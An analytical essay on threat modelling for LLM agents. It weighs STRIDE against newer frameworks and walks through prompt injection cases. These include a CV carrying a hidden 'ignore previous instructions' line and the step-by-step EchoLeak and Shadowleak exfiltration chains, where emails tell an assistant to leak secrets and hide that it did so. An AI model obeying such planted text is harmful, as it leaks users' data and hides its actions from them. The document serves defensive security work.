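# Scenario-driven threat modelling for AI agents and the limits of STRIDE

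## What are threat modelling, STRIDE and an LLM agent?

Threat modelling means working out, before an attack, how someone could make a system do harm and what its builders should change to prevent it. Engineers do much of this while the system is still a design. STRIDE, the best-known method, is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials spell its name. A team applies it to each part of a system in turn. Microsoft created it for products such as Windows and Office. Security teams now have to model a different kind of program, the agent. In an agent, a large language model (LLM, a program trained to continue text) chooses the next step in a loop and acts through tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system.

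### Four questions and a drawing

Adam Shostack, who ran threat modelling within Microsoft's secure development process, reduced the practice to four questions in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, according to Tufts University. In 2020 he and fourteen other practitioners and researchers built a short public statement around them, the Threat Modeling Manifesto. A team answers "What are we working on?" by describing the system, usually with a drawing. It answers "What can go wrong?" by listing threats. It answers "What are we going to do about it?" by choosing fixes, and may decide to live with a threat that would cost too much to remove. It answers "Did we do a good enough job?" by checking that the drawing still matches the code and that every threat on the list has a response.

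The Threat Modeling Manifesto defines threat modelling as analysing "representations of a system" for security and privacy concerns. A team therefore works from a simplified picture of the system and will tend to find only the threats to what it has drawn. The Manifesto doesn't prescribe a method for drawing the system or listing the threats. Teams usually draw data flow diagrams and often use STRIDE to list the threats.

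"Threat", "vulnerability" and "attack" have separate meanings here, although people often use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), the Microsoft memo that introduced STRIDE, defines a threat as anything that could happen, through malice or otherwise, with an undesirable effect on the system's resources. A vulnerability is a characteristic of the system that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit it. For example, the possibility that a stranger could read a payroll file is a threat, the file's loose permissions are a vulnerability, and opening the file is the attack.

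### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

A data flow diagram has four types of element. External entities are people and outside systems that the builders do not control; Microsoft's older articles call them interactors. Processes are running code. Data stores hold data at rest, for instance in files or databases. Data flows are movements of information between the other three, such as a network connection or a function call. By convention, entities are drawn as rectangles, processes as circles, stores as pairs of parallel lines and flows as arrows.

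For security work, Microsoft added a dotted line called the trust boundary. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* defined it as a place where the two sides operate at different levels of privilege. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives two examples: the line between the public internet and a company's private network, and the line between an ordinary program's memory and the operating system kernel's memory. A call that crosses the boundary often needs authentication (checking who is calling) and authorization (checking whether the caller is allowed to make the request), and the receiver may have to treat incoming data as untrusted until it has validated it.

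In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues use an example to show how much the threats an analyst finds depend on the system diagram. A fictional company, Fabrikam, wants a server that collects accounting files from its sales staff's laptops, analyses them and produces weekly reports. The first diagram showed data entering the analysis database but nobody reading it. The designer had left out the reader because the customer had not mentioned one, and so missed every threat concerning who may see the results. The revised diagram adds a reader. It also reduces the laptops, which the first draft showed in detail, to external entities, because an attacker who controls a laptop can send the server anything, with or without Fabrikam's software.

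Real diagrams are larger than Fabrikam's, and Shostack put the typical range at 10 to 150 elements. He also said Microsoft originally chose this kind of diagram because engineers understand it easily and because many attacks on software involve data flowing through the system.

### The six categories

Each STRIDE category is the failure of one property that a secure system should have. The definitions and most of the examples here come from *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007), a chart from Microsoft's training material.

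Spoofing means impersonating someone or something else, such as a colleague or the website microsoft.com. Tampering means modifying data or code, such as a program file on a disk or a packet crossing a network. Repudiation means denying an action when the system has no record to prove otherwise. Information disclosure means exposing information to someone who has no right to see it. Denial of service means stopping or degrading a service, for instance by crashing a server or overloading it. Elevation of privilege means gaining capabilities that nobody authorized. The classic example is a remote internet user running commands on a machine, but an ordinary user becoming an administrator also counts.

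Some STRIDE categories apply only to certain elements of a system. For example, an analyst need not check a data flow for repudiation (denying an action) or a database for elevation of privilege (gaining privileges). Microsoft's teams therefore used a grid called "STRIDE per element", which lists the categories to check for each type of element.

| Category | Property it violates | External entity | Process | Data store | Data flow |
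|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | yes | yes | | |
| Tampering | Integrity | | yes | yes | yes |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | yes | yes | logs only | |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | | yes | yes | yes |
| Denial of service | Availability | | yes | yes | yes |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | | yes | | |

The analyst then checks each element of the diagram against the grid. For the flow from Fabrikam's laptops to its server, Hernan and colleagues noted that someone could alter the sales data as it crosses the internet (tampering), read it (information disclosure), or block the server on the last day of the quarter, when an outage would hurt the company most (denial of service). They checked the server process for all six STRIDE threats. For instance, an attacker could impersonate the collection process and gather everything the sales staff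 tried to submit.

Hernan and colleagues did not worry much about which label a threat received. Deleting a salesperson's machine from the list of approved systems could count as denial of service or tampering, and they called it tampering. They also advised analysts not to spend too much effort tracing how one threat leads to another. That advice keeps the analysis manageable, but they acknowledged a drawback. They could not show that components that are each immune to a threat stay immune when combined into a system, and they observed that threats often appear only when components are combined. Critics who think STRIDE is insufficient for agents begin with this limitation.

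### Where STRIDE came from

STRIDE was introduced in a memo by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, dated April 1, 1999, which already sets out all six categories. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly gives the date as 2008. The mistake may be easy to make because, as Shostack recounts in *20 Years of STRIDE*, the memo appeared in an internal Microsoft journal and outsiders could not read it for more than a decade. In his view, the memo was new because it gave structure to the search for threats, whereas experts had until then presented the results of their own hard thinking.

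Kohnfelder and Garg sorted threats into the six categories and noted under each which kinds of product were susceptible (server operating systems, desktop applications and so on), but the grid matching categories to diagram elements came later. Early threat modelling at Microsoft often relied on brainstorming, which may work for experts but gave uneven results and little help to everyone else. Two Microsoft employees, Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard, then analysed records of known vulnerabilities, and "STRIDE per element" derives from that unpublished work. Shostack wrote that the grid reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issues updates. He did not claim that it applies universally; another organization might extend the list or replace it. Even so, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues describe STRIDE as the de facto baseline of the field.

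### The parts of an agent

The model at the centre of an agent receives a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), called the prompt, and generates text by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next. An agent's prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever else the surrounding software adds.

The surrounding software lets this text predictor take actions. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle complaints, and a customer writes that a parcel never arrived. The software assembles a prompt from the shop's instructions, a description of the available tools and the customer's message. The model outputs a request to look up the order. Ordinary code performs the lookup, adds the result ("lost in transit") to the prompt and runs the model again. The model then outputs a request to issue a refund. The code issues it, adds the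 confirmation to the prompt and runs the model a third time, and the model writes a reply to the customer. Engineers call this cycle of thinking, acting and observing the ReAct pattern, short for "reason and act".

In an agent, the model's output determines the order of the steps. A conventional program could do the same job, but a programmer would have fixed that order beforehand. Agents vary in how much they leave to the model. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes security standards, describes a range from hardcoded workflows to fully conversational agents, whose every decision depends on the conversation so far and the model's reasoning.

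A tool is any function, API (an interface through which one program calls another), database or program that the agent can call. Developers used to connect each tool by hand. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for these connections. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), and its latest version dates from July 2026. In the preceding version, described in Model Context Protocol (2025), the application that contains the model is the host, and connectors inside it, called clients, communicate with servers. A server can offer tools for the model to call, resources (data for the user or the model to use) and prompts (ready-made message templates). The party that runs a server may be unrelated to the party that built the agent, in which case a trust boundary runs between them.

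Agents also need information that the model did not learn in training. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. The agent in the shop example might look up the shop's returns policy this way.

An agent can have short-term and long-term memory. Short-term memory covers the current session, including the steps so far, the tools called and their results. Long-term memory is kept in external storage and persists between sessions, so the shop's agent can recall in May that a customer complained in March. Anything that enters long-term memory can therefore influence tasks that begin long after the person or system that supplied it has stopped interacting with the agent.

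Some systems divide work among several agents. One may coordinate while others search, write or check. The agents send each other messages, sometimes through a standard called Agent2Agent, and each agent receives these messages as more text in its prompt.

A data flow diagram would normally show the agent's code and its model as processes, the memory and the document collection as data stores, and the customer and outside tools as external entities. These categories fit imperfectly because, as *Taking Maestro in Stride* by the security firm Bishop Fox argues, an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

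### Instructions and data in one stream

Retrieved passages, tool results, stored memories and messages from other agents all reach the model in the same form as the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C wrote that a model has no internal distinction between data and instructions, only the "next token". A developer can put labels around a customer's email to mark it as data, but the labels are tokens too. They make the model less likely to treat a sentence in the email as a command, but they cannot rule it out.

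In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by getting text into the prompt that the model follows as though the developer or the user had written it. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, as when a customer tells the shop's agent to forget its refund limit. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in something the system will later read, and may have no access to the system itself. David C's example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The recruiter can't see the hidden line and submits the CV for scoring.

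Security engineers tend to recognize the pattern from SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. The well-understood fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent exists for a model because it has no separate channels for instructions and data. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions over data, or try to detect injected text before it reaches the model, but he sees both as attempts to impose a distinction that the technology does not have. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

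### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does harm only when the agent has the authority to carry it out. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, a term they used long before LLMs existed.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own system directory, where the operators had given it permission to write. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One day a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that directory and let it overwrite the bills.

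Nothing in this chain malfunctioned. Hardy insisted that the compiler's code had been correct when written and became wrong only when the operators added the permission. He traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the company. It had no way to state which authority it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf.

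OWASP applies the idea to an agent that can run database queries. Suppose a company's agent connects to the staff database through a service account that can read every table, while an employee who uses the agent may see only their own record. The employee asks for a colleague's salary, claiming it is for an audit. The model writes the query and the agent's code sends it. The database checks the agent's own credentials, which are valid, and returns the salary. With indirect injection, the same request could come from a line hidden in a document that an honest employee asked the agent to summarize.

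STRIDE covers this under elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of that threat include a server that performs privileged operations for an unauthorized user because it doesn't first take on that user's identity. OWASP similarly proposes giving the agent only the privileges the task needs and checking whether the person prompting it is allowed to do what they ask. Hardy went further and wanted programs to hold "capabilities", references that both identify a file and authorize its use, so that a user who names an output file must also supply the right to write to it.

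Whether such remedies carry over in full is disputed. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy's compiler could identify which file name came from the user and lacked only a way to act on that information, whereas a model that processes everything as one stream cannot reliably identify whose request it is serving. David C advises designers to assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and to judge the damage by what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

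## What does STRIDE miss when it is applied to an agent?

Critics who find STRIDE insufficient for agents often use the example of an email assistant that reads an employee's mail, searches the company's documents and answers questions about both. In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, the security architect Christian Schneider (2026) outlines a STRIDE review that every component of such an assistant passes. He then cites EchoLeak, which researchers demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, as the kind of attack the review would miss.

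### A review that every component passes

Schneider's assistant has four components: code that takes in mail, a retriever that finds relevant passages, the model, and connectors to other services. If the reviewer treats all four as processes, the "STRIDE per element" grid gives six categories to check for each, or 24 checks in all.

Suppose the reviewer starts with the mail code. It logs in to one mailbox with its own credentials and can't open anything else. Ordinary mail checks partly verify that senders are who they claim to be, and encryption stops anyone from reading or altering messages in transit. Strangers can still email the employee, but a mailbox is meant to receive their email too, so the mail code passes the review.

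The retriever searches only what the employee is already allowed to open, so it discloses nothing new to them. It filters the text it finds and never runs that text as code. Only employees with an account can query the model, and only administrators can edit its standing instructions. The connectors call only services on an approved list and check permissions on every call. A log records each call in case anyone later denies making it. The reviewer passes these three components as well.

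Each of these answers is reasonable, but the questions covered only whether an outsider can break into a component, so the reviewer never considered what an outsider's text might do after arriving by a permitted route.

### EchoLeak step by step

Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and published it in June as CVE-2025-32711. It knew of no customers attacked this way. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack from public material. They did not reproduce it and had no access to Microsoft's filters, so part of their account is inference.

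The attacker has no account at the victim's company and cannot query Copilot. They can only send an email. For the attack to work, the employee only has to use Copilot as usual.

1. The email arrives. Microsoft ran a classifier to catch injected instructions, so the attacker words them as an ordinary business request to the human recipient, and the classifier lets the email through.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. The retriever selects the email as relevant and places it in the prompt beside internal documents. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about LLM security, notes that Aim Labs made this more likely by filling the email with passages that matched questions employees often ask, for example about taking leave.
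3. The model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attacker needed another way out.
4. The answer passes through a filter that removes external links. The filter caught the usual way of writing a link in Markdown (a plain-text notation for formatting), but missed a variant that puts the address on a separate line. At this point the employee would still have to click.
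5. To remove the need for a click, the attacker has the model present the link as an image, which the chat window loads automatically. Here the content security policy, a list of the sites from which the page may load material, would block the attacker's server.
6. The list did allow a Microsoft Teams service that fetches previews of other web addresses. The attacker routes the image through it. The Teams service requests the attacker's address, with the secret inside, and the attacker reads the secret in their server's log.

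The email also told the model not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Reddy and Gujral matched these steps to OWASP's lists and to a US government catalogue of security controls, but not to STRIDE. Matching them to STRIDE using Shostack's definitions of the six categories gives roughly the following result.

| What happens | Safeguard that failed | Nearest STRIDE category |
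|---|---|---|
| Email with instructions arrives | Injection classifier | Spoofing or tampering, both debatable |
| Retriever puts it beside internal documents | None kept outside mail apart | Tampering, if adding text to a prompt counts |
| Model collects secrets for the sender | None | Elevation of privilege |
| Answer carries the secret in a link | Link filter | Information disclosure |
| Chat window loads the image through Teams | Content security policy | Information disclosure |
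| Answer leaves out the email | None | Repudiation, loosely |

Denial of service is the only STRIDE category absent. The injection is the hardest step to label. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. Neither fits neatly, because the sender does not have to forge an identity or alter anything that already exists. Elevation of privilege fits better once the model acts, because the sender can then use the employee's access.

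EchoLeak's outcome is easier to label. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both recorded it as information disclosure, although Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 and the database rated it 7.5.

### Missing categories or a poor search?

Critics tend to conflate two complaints about STRIDE. The first is that it has no category for what happens in an attack like EchoLeak. The second is that its categories would fit the attack well enough, but an analyst who examines components one at a time will never find it. Adding categories would address the first complaint but may not help much with the second.

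Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, presented it as a new technique and named it "LLM Scope Violation" (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*). The term means that an outsider's text gets the model to use data it should have kept out of the outsider's reach. Willison didn't think the pattern was new or needed its own term.

Schneider writes that STRIDE has no category for an attacker's intent that stays latent in a system. EchoLeak's email, for example, does nothing until someone asks a question that causes the retriever to fetch it from the mailbox. When an agent has long-term memory, the delay can be even longer, and the person who triggers the harm may not be the one who received the text.

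STRIDE can cover an attack that takes effect after a delay. Web developers, for example, have long had to deal with visitors who post a comment containing a script, which then runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page. A developer can recognize the script as code and make it inert before displaying it, but as David C's comparison with SQL injection showed, nobody can do that reliably with a sentence. The delay also makes the attack harder to find, because a reviewer who looks at the mailbox sees a permitted email, and one who looks at the model sees a permitted question from an employee.

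### Harm that lies in the chain

Schneider also argues that STRIDE splits one attack into separate assessments. He describes an attack in which the input biases what the retriever finds, the retrieved text shifts the agent's goal, the new goal leads to a tool call, and the tool call leaks the data. Microsoft's *Threat modeling AI* similarly warns that failures often occur where components meet rather than inside any one of them.

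In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, Leath and Huang (2026) ran their own scanning tool on an assistant that could run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. The scan mapped 169 data flows and reported nine threats. Four were of medium severity, and in each of these, data passed between components without being checked. A team might well postpone fixing any one of them, but together they left a user's input unchecked all the way from the chat window to the database.

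Leath and Huang were promoting their tool and chose a system that would show it off, but their example suggests a more specific fault than missing categories. The tool classifies threats using both a variant of STRIDE and MAESTRO, a seven-layer framework for agents. It had already found all four gaps, but a team that rated each one separately would still have underestimated them.

Attackers chained steps together long before agents existed, so Hernan and colleagues' caveat about combining components already applied. Agents make the problem worse because a programmer no longer sets the order of the steps. An agent with five tools can make four calls in 625 different sequences, counting repeats (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). A sixth tool raises that figure to 1,296 but adds only six questions to the reviewer's grid. Most of those sequences are harmless or pointless, and the grid doesn't help an analyst find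 the few that aren't.

### Did every part work as designed?

In the 2026 conference talk *Every Component Passed Review*, Schneider says that the failure in EchoLeak "wasn't a bug" and that the system moved through legitimate states until it compromised itself. This is probably the most quoted kind of argument against STRIDE, but EchoLeak is a rather poor example of it.

Three safeguards failed. The link filter missed a valid way of writing a link. The Teams service would fetch an address that an attacker had chosen, which Reddy and Gujral class as server-side request forgery, a flaw that OWASP lists for ordinary web applications. The classifier missed the email. A security engineer could have found and fixed two of these three flaws without knowing anything about agents.

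Schneider's list of four components also omits the chat window, through which the secret left when the window loaded the image. If the reviewer had drawn the chat window and the flow from it to outside servers, the grid would have required a check of that flow for information disclosure. Fabrikam's first diagram similarly left out the reader.

Shadowleak, which *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes, is a better example of an attack through permitted functions. It worked on ChatGPT Deep Research, a research agent, when the user had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions told the agent to find sensitive messages in the inbox, put them in a web address and visit it. The agent was meant to read mail and visit web pages. The request came from the service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of it on company computers. As with EchoLeak,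 the developer fixed the problem, and there is no evidence of a public campaign against victims.

STRIDE has a category even for Shadowleak, which is another case of the confused deputy and belongs under elevation of privilege. It is hard to find because every permission check correctly passes, since the agent is allowed to read the mail and open the page. The reviewer has to ask on whose behalf the agent is doing so.

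### Roles, boundaries and chance

Bishop Fox criticises STRIDE because one agent can have several roles in the diagram. An analyst who draws the agent as a process still covers all six categories, since STRIDE already applies all six to a process. The greater difficulty is deciding how far to trust the agent. It may be a trusted insider when it reads the staff database, but could be acting for an attacker when it has just read a supplier's website.

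Whether STRIDE is enough depends on what the agent can do, as Bishop Fox shows with the example of an agent that books business travel. In the simplest version, the agent only looks up approved suppliers and employee profiles in an internal database. Bishop Fox finds that replacing it with a conventional program would not materially change the threats, and that STRIDE is enough. STRIDE is no longer enough when the agent can also call airlines' systems and the company's approval process, because an airline's reply could then contain instructions to skip the approval. Because of this trust problem, some organizations treat their own agents as insider threats from the start.

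Leath and Huang argue that an agent's trust boundaries move. A conventional program crosses the same boundaries in the same places each time, whereas one message may lead a model to read a file, query a database and send the result to an outside address. But the boundaries don't move in this example. The agent's tools and permissions fix which boundaries it could cross, and the analyst can draw all of them. The model's output determines which ones it crosses in a given run. The argument is stronger when the agent can acquire new tools while running, since a diagram from the design stage will then be missing some of the flows.

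Unpredictable behaviour is a separate difficulty. In a 2026 security blog post, Microsoft says that teams must reason about ranges of behaviour, including rare but severe failures, rather than rely on a single expected outcome. This seems right, but it has little to do with STRIDE's categories. An analyst can list "the agent sends payroll data to a stranger" as a threat whether it would happen every time or once in a thousand runs. The uncertainty does affect how the team rates the threat and tests the fix. A classifier that stops an injected email today may let a reworded one through tomorrow, so one successful test is weak evidence that the fix works.

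Some harm needs no attacker. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, says existing methods often overlook agents whose goals drift from what their owners intended. His example is a corrupted trading agent that maximizes losses, but the word "corrupted" suggests an attacker. Bishop Fox gives a clearer example, in which the travel agent books flights for the wrong year because they are cheaper. Nobody has impersonated anyone, altered a record or gained a permission. This case strongly supports the complaint about missing categories, which EchoLeak can't support because it involved an attacker.

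### What STRIDE's defenders say

Shostack (2026), who defends STRIDE, writes in *PHANTOM-B* that it "may not always respond" to threats specific to LLMs, and he offers a separate checklist for the parts of a system that contain an LLM. He still applies STRIDE to the whole system, including those parts, and thinks data flow diagrams can represent LLMs and MCP servers without new symbols.

His colleague Adrienne Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, agrees that nobody can model an LLM the way they would model a traditional database, but she thinks the four questions still apply. She also objects to replacing STRIDE with a long catalogue of AI threats, because in her firm's work with clients, engineers who spend an afternoon on such a catalogue keep arriving at threats they already had from STRIDE, and then lose interest in continuing. Shostack + Friends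 Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* proposes keeping structures such as STRIDE and asking how AI changes the answers.

STRIDE's critics also grant that it has some use. Huang calls it a solid foundation that needs significant additions. Schneider says it still works for the component-oriented parts of an architecture and that his method adds to it. Bishop Fox's summary says that AI "doesn't break STRIDE", but a few lines later says that the framework breaks down for agents. Few critics or defenders seem to think a team should stop using STRIDE or rely on STRIDE per element alone.

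Prompt injection can go under tampering or elevation of privilege, but this is the weakest defence of STRIDE because someone has to think of the attack before filing it. Shostack intends his new checklist as a set of prompts, and warns that a threat people find with it may not fit any one heading. If STRIDE's categories are prompts too, the word "tampering" should lead an engineer looking at a mailbox to imagine a polite email that gives orders to the assistant. Many engineers would now think of that attack, but only because they have already heard of prompt injection.

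### Applying STRIDE to the whole path

Schneider gives the strongest reply. He writes that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant if analysts apply STRIDE to each component, but not if they apply it to the attack path.

Two of the original six STRIDE categories are enough to expose the attack if we treat everything between the stranger who sends the email and the server that receives the secret as one element. The stranger's message could make the assistant search the employee's documents, which the stranger has no right to do. That is elevation of privilege. Anything the employee is allowed to read could then reach a server outside the company through an image in the chat window, which is information disclosure.

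EchoLeak is therefore evidence that STRIDE's procedure fails to lead analysts to the attack, not that STRIDE lacks the categories for it. An analyst has to choose the path before asking these questions, and a grid of components doesn't show how to choose one.

Even this support is limited, because Schneider wrote his review after Aim Labs had published the attack, to illustrate what a typical reviewer might conclude. It is not a record of how Microsoft reviewed Copilot. Microsoft had built a classifier against injected instructions, and a filter against external links and a policy against images from unknown sites to stop data leaking through them. Whatever method its engineers used, they had evidently identified the main threats. The attacker got through because all of these safeguards had gaps.

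Each of those three safeguards protected only one step. Reddy and Gujral propose blocking the whole path by never letting Copilot use email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. They did not test this rule, but they expect that it would make EchoLeak fail by design, whatever the email said and however the model formatted its links. The drawback is that Copilot would sometimes ignore an outside email that the employee needed.

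## Can STRIDE be extended, and what do newer frameworks change?

Security researchers and vendors have responded to STRIDE's limits with agents in three ways. Some redefine its categories or add new ones. Some divide the system differently, by technical layer or by asset, before they look for threats. Others compile lists of agent threats or attack techniques for a team to check its system against. These approaches provide many new names for threats, but it is less clear how much they help a team find the path of an attack like EchoLeak.

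### New meanings for the six categories

Mauri and Damiani adapted STRIDE to machine learning in 2021, before agents became common, with a method called STRIDE-AI. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to identify threats to machine learning assets such as datasets and training environments. STRIDE-AI therefore mostly concerns how people build a model, whereas EchoLeak's email reached a finished model through ordinary use.

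*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) uses the same name for a separate method that gives each STRIDE category a meaning for AI. Spoofing becomes impersonation of a model, as when a service offers free GPT-4 access and records the code that people paste into it. Tampering becomes poisoning of the training data or the model. Repudiation becomes losing the record of what produced an output. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which someone might query a medical model until they can reconstruct patients' data. Denial of service becomes exhausting the model's computing resources with costly inputs, and elevation of privilege becomes getting a model to ignore its safety training.

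These examples should help an engineer who knows STRIDE but not machine learning, but they are narrower than the original categories, so they work better as additions than as replacements. A team that took information disclosure to mean only model inversion would miss EchoLeak, where the secrets came from documents in the prompt, not training data.

The analyst draws the data flows, marks where data enters or leaves a part whose behaviour is probabilistic, and checks each of these boundaries for the six reinterpreted threats. The analyst then draws attack trees and gives each threat a risk score by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each rated from 1 to 5. A score of 20 or more is critical. Finally, the analyst uses the scores to choose fixes.

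Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tried this on a chatbot that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. They assembled 50 hostile prompts in five groups of ten and ran each one three times. Two reviewers counted an attack as successful if the chatbot strayed from its job, revealed its standing instructions or produced prohibited content. At first 80% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers then stripped markup from retrieved documents, put labels around the text of emails, and repeated the attacks, and the rate fell to 15%. (Some rates for single groups, such as 85%, can't be exact shares of 30 responses, so they are presumably rounded.)

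That result measures the two defences, which a team could adopt without using STRIDE-AI. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also say that their method correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. But they cite a 2023 paper on that attack, so they knew about it before they started. A test of the method would have to compare analysts who used it with analysts who used ordinary STRIDE.

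Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM in the Middle*, give some reason to think that older threat categories still cover many attacks on LLM-based systems. They narrowed 2,217 references on attacks and defences for these systems to 198, and sorted the threats by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, three of the six properties behind STRIDE. They then examined how the threats vary between kinds of system, such as chatbots, RAG systems and agents, and with design choices such as where the prompt's text comes from and what resources the system can reach. The categories stay the same for an agent, but which threats apply and how much they matter can change. However, categories this broad will fit almost any attack once someone has described it.

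### Extra categories

Bandara and colleagues keep STRIDE's six categories and add an A for "AI agent-specific attacks". The new category covers prompt injection, context poisoning (planting misleading text in what the model reads or remembers), unsafe tool use and subversion of the model's reasoning.

Each of STRIDE's original six categories corresponds to a property that needs protecting, whereas the A category groups attacks by the technology they exploit. It therefore overlaps with the others, since a prompt injection that leaks a document is both an agent-specific attack and information disclosure. The category still has some value as a reminder to the analyst. In Schneider's imagined review, someone checking the mail code under A would have had to consider whether an email could carry instructions to the model.

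ASTRIDE is also an automated platform. The user submits a system diagram, such as a data flow diagram. Three vision-language models, which take images as well as text, each list the threats they detect, the components affected and possible fixes. Another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, compares the three lists and writes the final threat model.

Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language models on synthetic diagrams labelled with threats and fixes. They generated about 1,200 records automatically and used two-thirds for training and a sixth each for validation and testing. Training took about 27 minutes.

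Bandara and colleagues' evaluation consists of loss curves (loss measures how far a model's output is from the expected answer) and sample outputs. For one model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, the loss on the validation diagrams was up to three times the loss on the training diagrams. They acknowledge this as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model fitted its training examples too closely to do as well on new ones. In the sample output, the same model found only prompt injection before the extra training, but afterwards it also listed context poisoning and unsafe tool use.

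The evaluation shows that the models learn to put ASTRIDE's labels on diagrams, but it doesn't measure how many real threats they find or miss, or how many false ones they report. Bandara and colleagues claim a significant gain in accuracy, but they give no accuracy score, even for the 200 or so records they set aside for testing. Training on diagrams that carry these labels would probably make a model use them more often, whether or not a new system had the weaknesses they describe. Like human analysts, the models are also limited to what somebody has drawn.

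In *Agentic AI Security*, Novack (2025) proposes adding two categories to STRIDE and calls the result STRIDE+LM. He works for Aiceberg, which sells AI security products. The first category, "lack of accountability", covers actions for which nobody is clearly responsible. The second, "misunderstanding", covers a model's bad judgements, whether caused by missing context or by an attacker. He sorted 25 threats from two OWASP lists and found that seven could go into the new categories, which leaves 18 for the original six.

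Seven may be too many, because Novack's table of threats that need novel controls includes prompt injection and tool misuse, which can both go under elevation of privilege as cases of the confused deputy. His "misunderstanding" category does fill a gap, however. It covers mistakes with no attacker behind them, such as those of Bishop Fox's travel agent.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) is probably the best-known framework for agents that changes how the analyst divides the system. The analyst begins with layers instead of the elements of a data flow diagram. Huang presents it as expanding the categories of STRIDE and of two older methods, PASTA, which centres on risk, and LINDDUN, which centres on privacy.

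| Layer | What it contains | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Agents in use, with the people, applications and other agents they deal with | An attacker gets an agent to misuse its tools |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including agents that do security work | An attacker poisons a security agent's data |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Logs expose sensitive data |
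| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The servers or cloud services that run the agents | An attacker hides malicious code in a software image |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Libraries and toolkits for building agents | A library contains malicious code |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document collections and RAG | An attacker inserts malicious data into a RAG pipeline |
| 1. Foundation models | The underlying model | The model has a hidden trigger |

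The analyst assigns each component to a layer and works through Huang's list of threats for that layer. Huang lists about fifty threats in all. The analyst then looks for threats that cross layers. The team scores each threat by likelihood and impact, plans fixes, and keeps monitoring the system after making them. The result is a ranked list of threats and fixes, organized by layer.

The layers draw attention to things that a data flow diagram often leaves out, such as the libraries used to build the agent or the registry where it finds other agents. The lists are long, but none of the seven names prompt injection, which Huang mentions only later, as a threat to conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs.

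Huang's cross-layer threats come closest to covering attack chains. He lists five kinds: supply chain attacks, movement from one compromised layer to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread between agents. In his example, an attacker exploits a weakness in the infrastructure (layer 4) to reach a running agent and then plants malicious data in its data store (layer 2). The data goes into the next model update and corrupts the model (layer 1). A reviewer who checked only the data store could easily overlook the infrastructure as a way in.

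Huang advises analysts to look at how layers interact and how a weakness in one might affect the others, but he doesn't explain how to follow a chain from start to finish. Seven layers make 21 pairs, which a team could check one by one. But EchoLeak passed through at least four layers, if we put the retriever in data operations, the link filter in the agent framework and the chat window in the ecosystem, with the model between them. Checking pairs would reveal parts of this path but not show that together they connect a stranger's email to the stranger's server.

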